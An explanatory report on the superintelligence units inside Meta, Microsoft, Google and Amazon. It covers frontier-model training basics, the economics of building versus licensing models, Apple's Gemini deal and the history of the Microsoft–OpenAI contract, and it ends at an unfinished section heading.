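# Superintelligence units inside large technology companies: how they are built and how to judge them

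## What a superintelligence unit is and which companies have one

A superintelligence unit is a group inside a large technology company that builds the company's own most advanced AI models. Two companies use the word "superintelligence" in the group's name. Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, and Microsoft followed that November with the MAI Superintelligence Team (MAI is Microsoft AI, the division it belongs to). Google and Amazon have groups that do much the same work under plainer names. All of them are trying to build *frontier models*, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The frontier moves every few months, so a company can fall behind it without its models getting worse.

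The parent companies were already rich from search advertising, social networks, office software or online retail before they set up these units. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, depend on income from their models.

### How a frontier model comes about

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, chunks of text that are usually a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model calculates how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Customers who build on a model generally pay by the token, and software agents that run around the clock use many tokens. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), which announced a batch of cheaper models in November, opened with the pitch that "token spend skyrockets".

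A model calculates its output using *parameters*, the numbers it learns in training. Amazon's newest model, Ergo, has 1.1 trillion of them, according to Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*. Many large models now use a design called mixture of experts, in which the parameters form separate blocks and the model uses only a few blocks for each token. The parameters in those blocks are called *active parameters*. Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total and 80 billion active ones, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026), in *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一*, so it uses about 3% of its parameters for each token. The total is a rough guide to how much a model can store, while the active count is a better guide to the cost of running it.

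Training has two stages. In *pre-training* the model sees an enormous quantity of text and other data and tries to predict what comes next. After each attempt the training software adjusts the parameters slightly, in the direction that would have made the right answer more likely. Trillions of tokens later the developers have a base model, which has absorbed a great deal but is bad at following instructions. *Post-training* turns it into something people can use. Developers show it good answers to imitate, then set it tasks and reward success, for instance when a program it wrote passes its tests. Step-by-step reasoning, the use of software tools and the habit of refusing dangerous requests come largely from this stage. (MAI-Base-2 had completed only the first stage when Microsoft announced it in October 2026, so comparing it with a finished chatbot makes little sense.)

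A company could skip pretraining and post-train someone else's base model. *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta's announcement of its current top models, gives one reason to do both. It compares the larger of these models, Muse Wonder Full, with an older and smaller one, Muse Spark 1.3, by plotting scores on the kinds of task that post-training targeted against scores on kinds that it did not. At a given score on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted ones than the older model's trend would predict. Meta attributes this to the larger, stronger base model. Meta measured its own models, but if the pattern is general, the quality of the base model limits how far gains from post-training carry over to other kinds of task.

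All this takes *compute*, or computing power, and engineers measure the compute spent on training in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total in FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. To make a prediction, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four steps more. Take a model with 80 billion active parameters and suppose, purely for the sake of the sum, that it trains on 30 trillion tokens. The total is 6 × (80 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²), or about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One *accelerator*, a chip specialised for AI arithmetic, would need some 450 years for that at a sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Ten thousand of them would need about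 17 days. Post-training and the many experiments that precede a big run come on top.

### What a platform company brings, and what else it wants

*Platform companies*, such as Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, already own widely used products, a cloud business or both, and can put AI into them. The part of a platform company that builds its frontier models is its *in-house unit*. OpenAI and Anthropic are *independent labs* because building frontier models is their main business.

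Money is the most visible difference. Amazon forecasts capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) of $220 billion for 2026, according to Herrera. Witman (2026) reports in *A 44-minute call and a memo* that Meta expects $130 billion to $145 billion, nearly double the previous year's $72.2 billion. The existing products matter as much. Google's Gemini app has passed 950 million monthly users, according to ANI's *Alphabet Restructures AI Leadership; Demis Hassabis Takes Top Scientist Role* (2026). Meta can offer a new model to everyone who uses WhatsApp or Instagram. These businesses also supply data and realistic test problems. Amazon, for example, tests its models on tasks from its own operations, from retail to chip design.

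But a platform company has other interests besides a good model. Amazon rents data centres to Anthropic, offers Chinese models through its cloud, promotes its own Trainium chips, says it hosts the largest clusters of Nvidia's rival chips, and now gives away Ergo as an *open-weights* model, which anyone may download and run. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Herrera that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn’t leapfrog anyone". That may be enough for a company with Amazon's other income. Microsoft loses money if it damages OpenAI's standing, because it holds a stake in OpenAI that may be worth more than $100 billion, sells OpenAI's models to its cloud customers and uses them in its Copilot assistant. Yet in October Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told staff that Microsoft's own base model was better than an OpenAI counterpart, 凤凰网 reported.

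A company's other income softens the effect of failure, up to a point. In July 2026 Amazon put most of its flagship Nova models on what staff call "keep the lights on" status, which means that existing customers keep their support but development moves elsewhere (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*). Amazon went on selling computing power, whereas an independent lab that shelved most of its flagship models would be in serious trouble. Meta is less protected than its size suggests because it has bet so much. In an interview that Witman covers, the head of its unit recalled that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, repeatedly took him aside in late 2025 to warn that a bad model would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

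### The units in December 2026

The table gives the four American units whose parents fit the description most squarely.

| Unit | Founded | Head | Stated aim | Latest main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2010 as DeepMind; present form 2023 | Koray Kavukcuoglu | AGI | Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026); Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | June 2025 | Alexandr Wang | "Personal superintelligence" | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full (October 2026) |
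| Microsoft's MAI Superintelligence Team | November 2025 | Ali Farhadi, within Suleyman's division | "Humanist superintelligence" | MAI-Base-2, a base model (October 2026); MAI Code 2 (November 2026) |
| Amazon's Frontier Model Research | AGI organisation 2023; this group in the lead by July 2026 | Pieter Abbeel | Fast, cheap models for business agents and software work | Ergo (December 2026) |

Google's and Microsoft's units both changed heads in 2026. Suleyman led Microsoft's team when it started, and Farhadi runs it now. At Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day management in August 2026 and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, discusses the change alongside model delays and a string of senior departures. Kavukcuoglu, formerly the unit's chief technology officer, now leads it. He reports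 directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and oversees the Gemini app as well as research and model development, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*. He signed both autumn launch announcements. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) called that model Google's "latest frontier model" in October, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) followed four weeks later.

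Amazon set up an AGI organisation in 2023 under Rohit Prasad, who had long run its Alexa assistant. By July 2026 that organisation was in decline and had lost part of its staff, according to 李's *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI，All in“旗舰大模型*, published on a Chinese financial news site. Amazon also closed its AGI Lab, a research outfit less than two years old. Engineers and compute moved to Abbeel's group, which signed the Ergo announcement. Ergo, the Amazon model with the best claim to be near the frontier, came out after the company had dropped the AGI name.

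Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok models, as an independent lab in 2023. It is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. Alibaba, the Chinese retail and cloud group, develops the Qwen models. In September 2025, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, named artificial superintelligence as its long-term goal. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has a research team called Seed behind its Doubao chatbot. Apple, by contrast, licenses Google's Gemini models to improve its Siri assistant.

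### What a company takes on when it uses the word

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and *superintelligence* means AI that goes far beyond them. In practice, people blur the two. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* defines both terms together as AI that can equal or surpass human intelligence across a broad range of disciplines. Microsoft AI's later *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) also departs from the usual meaning, applying "superintelligence" to a single field.

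The companies' own phrases are looser still. Suleyman (2025), in *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision*, defines humanist superintelligence as advanced AI "designed to remain controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to humanity". That is a description of how the system should behave, and it sets no level of ability. A quite modest model could satisfy it. (Whether Microsoft keeps the promise of control is a separate matter, and a weightier one.)

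Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described "personal superintelligence" in a public letter in July 2025 as AI that helps each person pursue their own goals. "Personal" refers to who gets the system. Meta now speaks of "bringing personal superintelligence to the billions of people who use our products" and calls the Muse Wonder models a major leap towards it. Meta's demonstrations include planning a Saturday run and a wedding seating chart, which are useful tasks that a competent person could do in an afternoon.

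The name can still be taken at face value, as a research aim, because executives who describe such aims and arrange their own jobs around them are probably sincere. When Microsoft launched its team, Suleyman told Axios that performance gains would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, and that Microsoft was pursuing it. A company doesn't need recursive self-improvement to sell a transcription service. Hassabis said in August that AGI was "close at hand" and that leaving daily operations would let him concentrate on it.

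The name also helps with recruiting. Suleyman's founding statement ends with an invitation to get in touch, and the same page lists the specialisms the team is hiring for. Recruiting was harder for Zuckerberg in 2025, because Meta's previous model, Llama 4, had flopped. He needed somebody who could persuade the best researchers to leave their labs, and building superintelligence is a more attractive offer than fixing a failed model. The name can reassure investors too. Witman notes that they have reacted badly to each rise in Meta's spending, and a budget of that size is easier to defend if the goal is the most valuable technology ever made. Microsoft could also use the name to show that it was now free to pursue AGI, which an earlier contract with OpenAI had prohibited.

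Farhadi, who now leads Microsoft's team, has said little to support taking the name "superintelligence" at face value. When the Seattle news site GeekWire asked him about AGI in August 2026, he said, "I don’t understand what that means." His answer is only limited evidence, because the question was about AGI rather than superintelligence, and a researcher can find a term useless while building the systems that other people use it for. Still, if AGI has no clear meaning, superintelligence, which most people define as going beyond AGI, can hardly have a clearer one.

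Farhadi instead described a move from a "frontier lab" era to a "frontier ecosystem" era, in which training the strongest model is only part of the job and companies also have to connect models to a customer's data, software and ways of working. He expects companies to compete more on cost, reliability, specialisation and deployment at scale than on benchmark scores. For much business work, he calls a narrower model of equal quality at a fraction of the price "a no-brainer". Microsoft is building such a model for healthcare with the Mayo Clinic, trained on the hospital group's clinical data. The plan is sensible for a company that sells software to most large firms, but it doesn't depend on the idea of superintelligence.

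The units have so far shipped coding models, personal assistants, a cybersecurity model and image generators, which fits better with reading "superintelligence" as a label than as a research aim. The aim could still be real, since a company could sell all of these on the way to something much larger. But the name doesn't specify a level of ability, a date or a test, so outsiders can't use it to judge whether a company has delivered. They can instead check the companies' more modest promises about frontier models. Suleyman told Axios in November 2025 that his team would need "a good year or two" to produce them, which gives him until late 2027. Peter DeSantis, Amazon's AI chief, admitted in June 2026 that its models "haven't been at the frontier" and hoped to close the gap within a year, according to Stan (2026), in *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*. Halfway through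 that year he had Ergo, which beat the previous generation of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on Amazon's (2026) own software-engineering test but clearly lost to the current one.

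## Deciding whether to build, license or buy a frontier model

A company whose own models fall short of the frontier, as Amazon's did, can still offer customers a frontier model by paying another developer for one. A board therefore has to compare an in-house unit with several cheaper ways of getting a model before approving it.

The quickest option is to license a model. The company pays a developer such as Google or OpenAI, by the token or by the year, and can start work on its products at once. It could also download an open-weights model and train it further. Nobody can take back the downloaded file, but the company has no say in whether the developer releases a successor. Or it can buy a stake in a lab and obtain rights to the lab's models, as Microsoft did with OpenAI. A stake makes depending on the lab less expensive, because an investor that owns a quarter of its supplier gets back,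 on paper, a quarter of the profit the supplier makes from it.

Building a frontier model takes longer than licensing or buying one. When Microsoft launched its superintelligence team, Suleyman acknowledged that the company would need several years to be fully on the path to frontier research (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*). He called the goal *self-sufficiency*, meaning that a company can supply its products with competitive models without depending on another developer.

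### When building is cheaper

Suppose a licence costs p dollars per million tokens, while running a model of its own would cost the company c dollars per million in chips, electricity and other serving costs. Every million tokens that the company moves to its own model saves p − c. Against this the board has to set F, the yearly cost of the programme that produces the model: researchers, experiments and training runs. On cost alone, building pays once annual use exceeds

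F / (p − c) million tokens.

Suppose, for illustration, that F is $5 billion, p is $6 and c is $1. The company saves $5 per million tokens, so it has to process 10¹⁵ tokens a year to cover F. Spread over a billion users, that is about 2,700 tokens, or 2,000 words, per person per day. Few people exchange that much text with an assistant every day, but a software agent can use that much in one small task.

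The answer moves a good deal with the assumptions, and some matter far more than others.

| Illustrative case | Saving per million tokens | Break-even use per year |
|---|---|---|
| F = $5 billion, p = $6, c = $1 | $5.00 | 1 × 10¹⁵ tokens |
| Serving costs fall to a tenth of the licence price (c = $0.60) | $5.40 | 0.93 × 10¹⁵ |
| The programme costs $20 billion | $5.00 | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| The company's model can handle only a quarter of requests | $5.00 on that quarter | 4 × 10¹⁵ in total |
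| The company already has a cheap licence (p = $1.50) | $0.50 | 10 × 10¹⁵ |

In June 2026 Microsoft AI's developer keynote, *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), presented a model tuned for Excel as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and up to ten times more efficient. According to a footnote, the tenfold figure is a projection. Microsoft compared OpenAI's public prices with its own prices, scaled from one model size to another. The comparison may be a fair guide for a customer who pays OpenAI's list price, but it's a poor guide to Microsoft's own savings because Microsoft has its own contract with OpenAI. Even if the ratio is right, it lowers the break-even point in the table by only 7%. Once serving is cheap, the size of the programme and the share of requests its model can handle matter much more.

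The formula also assumes that the supplier charges by the token, but Apple's licence for Google's Gemini seems to work differently. Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year for Siri* (2025) put the price at about $1 billion a year for a model with 1.2 trillion parameters. Anthropic would have cost Apple $1.5 billion a year, according to APH Networks' *Apple to Reportedly Pay Google $1 Billion a Year*, which reposts a CNET story on Bloomberg's reporting. If the fee is flat, then at 10¹⁵ tokens a year Apple would pay $1 per million tokens to Google or $1.50 to Anthropic, and less per token as use grows. Building a model could then never save Apple more than the fee, so a $5 billion programme would lose money at any volume.

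The real terms, which the companies have not published, may be less generous than that. *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, a summary of press reports on the deal, cites a Financial Times report that describes the deal as a cloud contract rather than a licence, and cloud bills usually grow with use. Still, $1 billion is less than 1% of the capital expenditure that Meta expects this year, although that also covers the data centres behind Meta's apps and advertising. And $5 billion may well be too low a guess for the cost of a programme that stays at the frontier.

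A platform company with a cloud business has one advantage over Apple here, because it can sell its model to outside customers, whose tokens also count towards the break-even point.

The cost argument for building a frontier model is weakest when a company has a cheap licence. If it can already run a partner's model for little more than the serving cost, building its own would save almost nothing. Microsoft, with its access to OpenAI's models and intellectual property, is much nearer to this position than a company that pays list prices. It can save most by using smaller models for easier jobs, and it can build them without a superintelligence programme. The case for a frontier programme at Microsoft therefore has to rest on control and on what happens when the licence ends.

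A company that wants its own model ready when its licence ends has to start building before then. If the licence has five years left and a competitive model takes three years to build, the company has to start within two years. At the illustrative $5 billion a year, it will spend $15 billion before the model replaces anything. That spending protects the company from the terms the supplier would otherwise demand at renewal, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how bad those terms would be.

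### Dependence on a supplier

A company that licenses a frontier model could face very bad terms at renewal because of what economists call the *hold-up problem*. Several developers may compete for its business before it signs. Afterwards, its engineers fit their products to one model. They adjust instructions to suit how the model responds, test thousands of tasks on it and arrange servers for it, and much of this work is useless with any other model. If switching would cost the company $2 billion, the supplier can ask for almost $2 billion more at renewal and the company will still do better to pay. A company that expects such a demand will avoid tying its products closely to the model, which will make them worse even before renewal.

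How far this applies to AI models is debatable. A coding tool can often switch from one model to another within a day, which gives the supplier little power over its customer. The risk is greater where only one supplier is good enough, or where the supplier sells a rival product and so gains from its customer's difficulties. For example, Google makes Android, which competes with the iPhone, and OpenAI sells ChatGPT to many of the businesses that Microsoft wants for Copilot. A rival could harm its customer without raising prices, by keeping its newest model to itself for six months.

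But a board can buy protection against hold-up for much less than a research programme. It can sign a long contract with fixed prices, keep a second supplier ready, or insist on a copy of the model in its own data centres. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft had been seeking to extend its OpenAI partnership through 2030 while it worked on self-sufficiency with its own models.

The supplier's profit margin is a separate problem, even if nobody reopens the contract. Suppose an assistant costs $2 a month per subscriber to run and would attract 12 − P million subscribers at a monthly price of P dollars. A company that owned the model would earn the most by charging $7, with 5 million subscribers and a profit of $25 million a month. If a separate supplier owns the model and bears the $2 cost, its most profitable wholesale price is $7, and the platform company adds its own margin and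 charges $9.50. Only 2.5 million people subscribe. The supplier earns $12.5 million a month and the platform company $6.25 million, a quarter less in total than a single owner would earn, and customers pay more.

Economists call this double marginalisation. It is a reason to own the model, though again a contract can solve much of the problem. If the supplier takes a fixed yearly fee and charges only its costs for each extra token, the platform company has no reason to set the higher price. The reported deal between Apple and Google would have this effect if the fee is flat.

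An in-house model can also lower the price a company pays for a supplier's model, because the supplier knows the company could switch. For a company of Microsoft's size, that discount could be worth billions even if its own model were never used, and the break-even formula leaves it out. The alternative has to be credible, but it can come from another supplier. Apple had two outside suppliers to choose from, and Google won on price rather than performance, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple nears $1 billion Google deal for custom Gemini model*.

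### Fear of losing the platform

In public, executives cite cost and customer choice as their reasons. The best evidence of their private worries is an email that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates on 12 June 2019. The exchange, Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), later became public as a court exhibit with large parts blacked out.

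Scott said he had been wrong to be dismissive while OpenAI and Google's two AI groups, DeepMind and Google Brain, competed to build game-playing programs. Language models changed his mind. Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own copy of BERT-large, a Google language model whose design was already public, because its computing systems weren't up to the job. BERT-large had 340 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. Google had had the model for at least six months before Microsoft began, so by the time Microsoft caught up, Google had gained a year to put it into products and move on to larger ones. Scott could already see the results. Google Search had improved by ten percentage points on a measure of question answering that Microsoft tracked, and Gmail's automatic completion of sentences was getting "scarily good". He judged Microsoft to be several years behind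 in the scale of its machine learning.

Nadella forwarded his answer to Amy Hood, the finance chief, the same day. He wrote that the email explained why he wanted to "do this" and why Microsoft would then make sure its infrastructure staff delivered. Microsoft announced its first investment in OpenAI, worth $1 billion, the following month. Confino (2024) traces the company's AI investment to this exchange.

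The email is good evidence of motive because Scott was writing to his bosses rather than customers. He feared that Google's models would make its search engine and email better than Microsoft's, and that Microsoft would lack the skill to respond. Yet the immediate result was a deal with a partner. A company that is behind has reason to get a good model quickly, and getting one from a partner that already has it is faster than building one.

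Scott's stronger argument for building is that a company that doesn't train models forgets how to do it, or never learns. Microsoft had capable people in its search, vision and speech teams, but the core deep-learning groups inside them were small and had modest ambitions. Scott warned that even with more resources, these groups would have to go through a learning process before they could work at scale. Licensing a model doesn't give a company that experience. If the licence ends badly, the company starts where Microsoft was in 2019, when it had money and a published method but still needed half a year to produce a working copy.

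By 2026 the fear had shifted from search results to personal agents, which can shop or check a bank statement for their users. An agent that people consult before opening any app could weaken the company that makes the phone or the office software. *Apple’s new CEO sees early wins, but the honeymoon is over* (Herrera, 2026) quotes a post in which Gene Munster, an Apple investor, called such agents "the biggest risk to the Apple ecosystem". A platform company therefore badly needs to own the agent its customers use. It has less need to own the underlying model, provided the supplier can't withdraw that model or keep a better one for its own agent.

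### Models for customers' private data

Microsoft's commercial case for building its own models relies heavily on specialisation. The same Microsoft AI keynote introduced Frontier Tuning, a service that adapts Microsoft's models to one customer's work. The customer's tasks become a *reinforcement learning environment*, in which the model practises during post-training. Microsoft promised that only the customer would control the resulting model and benefit from its own data. It reported that a model tuned for the consulting firm McKinsey won more comparisons than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a tenth of the cost.

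Tuning of this depth requires access to a model's parameters, which an ordinary pay-per-token service doesn't give. The company could get that access without doing the pre-training itself, by using an open-weights model or a licence that includes the parameters. Microsoft's argument for training its own model is the origin of the data, which it described as clean and commercially licensed. It also said it had used no *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A bank or hospital worried about lawsuits might pay extra for such assurances, and Microsoft couldn't give them on its own authority for somebody else's model. It's uncertain whether enough customers care about this to cover a frontier programme's costs, and a keynote built around selected early adopters isn't enough evidence to tell.

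### Apple's decision to license

Apple could afford to build a frontier model but mostly chose not to. In January 2026, Apple and Google jointly announced a multi-year collaboration under which Apple's next models would be based on Gemini and Google's cloud technology (Google, 2026). Apple said it chose Google because Google offered the most capable foundation. Tim Cook, then chief executive, repeated this reason to investors later that month, according to MacRumors' *Apple Explains How Gemini-Powered Siri Will Work* (2026).

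Apple initially planned to use Gemini only until its own systems were ready, according to the Reuters account of Bloomberg's reporting in LexisNexis' *Apple to use Google's AI model to run new Siri*. Cook said Apple would continue some work independently, though 9to5Mac noted that this would not affect the Gemini deal.

The licence gives Apple complete access to Gemini in Apple's own data centres and lets it use Gemini to produce smaller models, The Information reported. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, and his colleagues described five new models to journalists in June. Four run on Apple's own chips, and Apple refined them using Gemini's outputs, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). This technique is called distillation, and Apple has Google's permission to use it. The fifth and strongest model, AFM Cloud Pro, runs on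 Nvidia chips in Google's cloud, and Apple says its quality is close to that of Gemini's frontier models.

Apple's engineers handle post-training and adapt models to run on phones, so the company has kept some of the skills that Scott found missing at Microsoft. But Apple writes in its technical description that all five models came from a common foundation, which it does not identify, and that pre-training ran on TPUs, Google's own accelerators. If Google ended the arrangement, Apple might have to replace the foundation, the training chips and the hosting for its best model at once.

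Google pays Apple more than $20 billion a year under their search agreement, Fortune (2026) reported, about twenty times the reported $1 billion price of Gemini. With that much at stake in the wider relationship, Google is less likely to demand harsher terms from Apple for Gemini. Few other companies could count on the same protection.

In Apple's own tests, its new models did far better than the old ones. Human graders preferred the main server model to its 2025 predecessor on 64.7% of text prompts and preferred the predecessor on 8.7%. The older models were a weak baseline, though, since they were the reason Apple needed help. Users have been less impressed with the new assistant, Siri AI. Its reviews were mixed by November, and Herrera judged it well behind the leading chatbots from OpenAI and Anthropic, and behind the personal agents from Meta and others. John Ternus, who succeeded Cook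 in September, described Siri as "primarily request-based today", meaning it mostly waits for instructions.

The evidence suggests that the product explains this at least as much as the licence does. If AFM Cloud Pro is close to the best Gemini model, Apple has a strong model but has so far put it in a cautious assistant. Ternus stressed security and users' awareness of what access they grant. Apple would have been just as cautious with a model it had trained entirely itself.

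The licence hasn't made AI cheap to run, either. Apple expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 47.9% to between 45% and 46% in the December quarter, and cites Siri AI and expensive memory chips. Tariff refunds had added about a point to the 47.9%. Apple also plans to limit use of some features that don't run on the device. A company that licenses a model and serves it itself still pays c in the break-even formula.

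Trying to manage without enough help also cost Apple money. In May it agreed to pay $250 million to settle a lawsuit over Siri's delayed launch, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026). That is about a quarter of one year's reported licence fee. But iPhone sales set a September-quarter record, so Apple has not yet lost its platform because of a second-rate assistant. Axios' *Tim Cook's legacy hinges on Apple's AI bet* (2026) points out that the licence may save Apple a great deal in the short term but leaves it dependent on Google for some of its most important AI.

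### Paying for both

A company that builds and licenses at the same time risks a common and expensive mistake, ending up paying for both a partner and its own programme without being able to drop either. Doing both can still look like the safe choice. Suleyman called Microsoft's position a "best-of-both environment", in which it is free to pursue its own superintelligence and can still work with OpenAI.

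A company can gradually end up paying for both a partner's model and its own. The in-house model is good enough for simple requests, but difficult ones still go to the partner. At the illustrative prices above, a company that uses 10¹⁵ tokens a year pays a partner $6 billion for all of them. If its own model handles a quarter of them, the partner's bill falls to $4.5 billion, but the company also pays $250 million to serve its own model and $5 billion for the programme, for a total of $9.75 billion. The board keeps both because the best features depend on the partnership and it fears the next renewal if it closes the programme.

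Paying for both a partner's model and an in-house one can still be sensible for a few years as insurance, provided the in-house model could take over the important work at a tolerable loss of quality if something went wrong. A tuned model that matches an OpenAI model in Excel is some evidence of this for spreadsheets, and much weaker evidence for everything else Copilot does. A board should ask which requests the company could move to its own model tomorrow, what customers would notice, and by what date the partner's bill is supposed to fall. If the programme's budget grows each year and that date keeps moving, the company has gained very little independence from its partner.

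Apple faces a smaller version of the same risk, because its stopgap could become permanent while it keeps funding its own model work. But its reported exposure to Google is about $1 billion a year, and it has not committed to matching frontier models. Amazon shelved most of its Nova models but kept building in-house.

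## Winning the contractual right to compete with a partner

A company that decides to build its own frontier model may have already signed away the right to do so, as Microsoft had. Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI gave it excellent models long before it could have built them itself, but in return restricted what its own researchers could attempt. Microsoft regained the right to pursue AGI in October 2025, and the two companies changed their terms again in April 2026.

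The companies have published summaries of these later agreements. Outsiders know the earlier terms mostly from press reports and from Nadella's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

### The 2019 licence and the AGI clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026) traces the wording from there in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under what became known as the *AGI clause*, Microsoft had no claim to anything OpenAI made after reaching AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI and could then cut off Microsoft's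 access, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*.

The clause was meant to keep a world-changing technology from ending up with a single profit-driven company. Microsoft gave up almost nothing by accepting it in 2019, because few people expected AGI soon. In return, Microsoft got early access to promising models, while OpenAI got money and computers. But the clause also let OpenAI end Microsoft's rights by announcing that it had achieved AGI, and the definition of AGI was loose enough for OpenAI to defend an early announcement.

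Microsoft's rights grew with its investment, which totalled $13 billion by 2023. It obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in 2020 and later to OpenAI's technology generally, though OpenAI could still sell its own products. Nadella testified that Microsoft could also place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, a number due to rise to one for every ten OpenAI employees, and could take part in "major decisions" that affected its sales of the technology (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). He maintained that these were rights over intellectual property and gave Microsoft no control of the company (Waters, 2026, *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit*).

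### What a licence gives an in-house team

Microsoft's licence gives it much more than a customer who pays by the token gets. It includes the *model weights* (the learned parameters, stored as files), so Microsoft can run a model in its own data centres and train it further. It also includes the model's architecture, the code that runs the model and the code for fine-tuning it. This saves an in-house team a lot of work, because the team can study a working frontier model and serve it efficiently without first building one.

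However, the weights don't show how OpenAI produced them. To build the next model, a team has to know which data to mix, which experiments failed and how to set up the rewards in post-training. OpenAI's contracts treat access to these research methods as a separate right, which an in-house unit probably needs more than it needs any single model.

A right to methods is also hard to enforce, because it is harder to prove that a partner explained a method incompletely than that it withheld a file. The Decoder reported that Suleyman complained for weeks that OpenAI wasn't meeting its obligations, and raised it directly with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Because OpenAI shared information selectively, Microsoft's teams struggled to understand techniques such as *chain of thought*, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. One practical answer is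 to place employees inside the lab, where they can learn things that nobody would think to write down.

Nadella was aware of the danger. "We were outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development," he testified, according to GeekWire, and he wanted Microsoft to keep building its own knowledge too. But he also said that Microsoft couldn't afford two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so OpenAI's needs took scarce computing power from Microsoft's own AI teams. Microsoft may therefore have thought it was giving up little by promising not to compete.

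### The ban and the cap

When Suleyman joined Microsoft in March 2024, the contract barred it from pursuing AGI on its own. The Wall Street Journal reported that the ban ran until 2030. The contract also capped the size of the models Microsoft could train, which Suleyman called "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. His researchers could work on smaller models and on post-training, according to Windows Report's *Mustafa Suleyman Says Microsoft Now Free to Chase AGI*.

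Descriptions of the cap often confuse computing speed with total computation. Goldman and Kahn define its unit, FLOPS, as calculations per second, which is a speed, but then call it a rough approximation of the cumulative computing power used in training, which is a total. Ten thousand accelerators running at the same speed perform ten times as many FLOP in 170 days as in 17. A limit on speed would therefore let a company train a model of any size if it were willing to wait, so a cap on how large a model Microsoft could train only makes sense as a limit on total FLOP.

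Even then, the cap limits the number of parameters only indirectly. Suppose it were 10²⁵ FLOP (the real figure isn't public). By the rule of thumb that training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens, Microsoft could train a model with 80 billion active parameters on about 21 trillion tokens, or one with 20 billion on about 83 trillion. So the cap pushed Microsoft towards small models trained for a long time, which are cheap to run and useful in products. It also kept Microsoft's researchers from getting practice with the largest runs, which Scott had found missing in 2019.

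OpenAI gained from these terms. It had given a much larger company its weights and many of its methods, and the ban stopped that company from using them to build a rival.

### AGI as a sum of money

When Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, the companies added a test called "Sufficient AGI" to their agreement. Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that the company's AI could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to. OpenAI's structure capped those profits at the time, so the test had a specific dollar threshold. The Information reported that the total for the earliest investors was about $100 billion, and Microsoft's share was $92 billion.

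OpenAI's board had to determine only that the AI was capable of earning $100 billion in profit, and Microsoft had to approve the method for determining this. The test therefore gave OpenAI a reason to produce optimistic forecasts and Microsoft a reason to find fault with every method. Press accounts shortened the test to "AGI means $100 billion in profit", which wrongly implied that OpenAI had to earn the money first.

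A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected the $92 billion return, with a footnote adding 20% a year from 2025. Four such increases would bring the figure to about $191 billion ($92 billion × 1.2⁴). If the AGI test followed the cap, its threshold would also have risen each year, regardless of progress in AI.

The new test protected Microsoft only in part, because the 2019 clause was still in force. By 2025 the two chief executives were openly arguing about it. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested AGI was within sight. Nadella dismissed such talk as hype and proposed a different standard, 10% annual growth in the world economy. Each man's view of AGI suited his company's position under the contract, so neither view was much use as a forecast.

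OpenAI wanted to reorganise its for-profit arm so that it could eventually sell shares to the public, but it needed Microsoft's approval. This gave Microsoft bargaining power, and it withheld approval while it pressed OpenAI to remove the AGI clause and grant it rights beyond 2030.

### The October 2025 agreement

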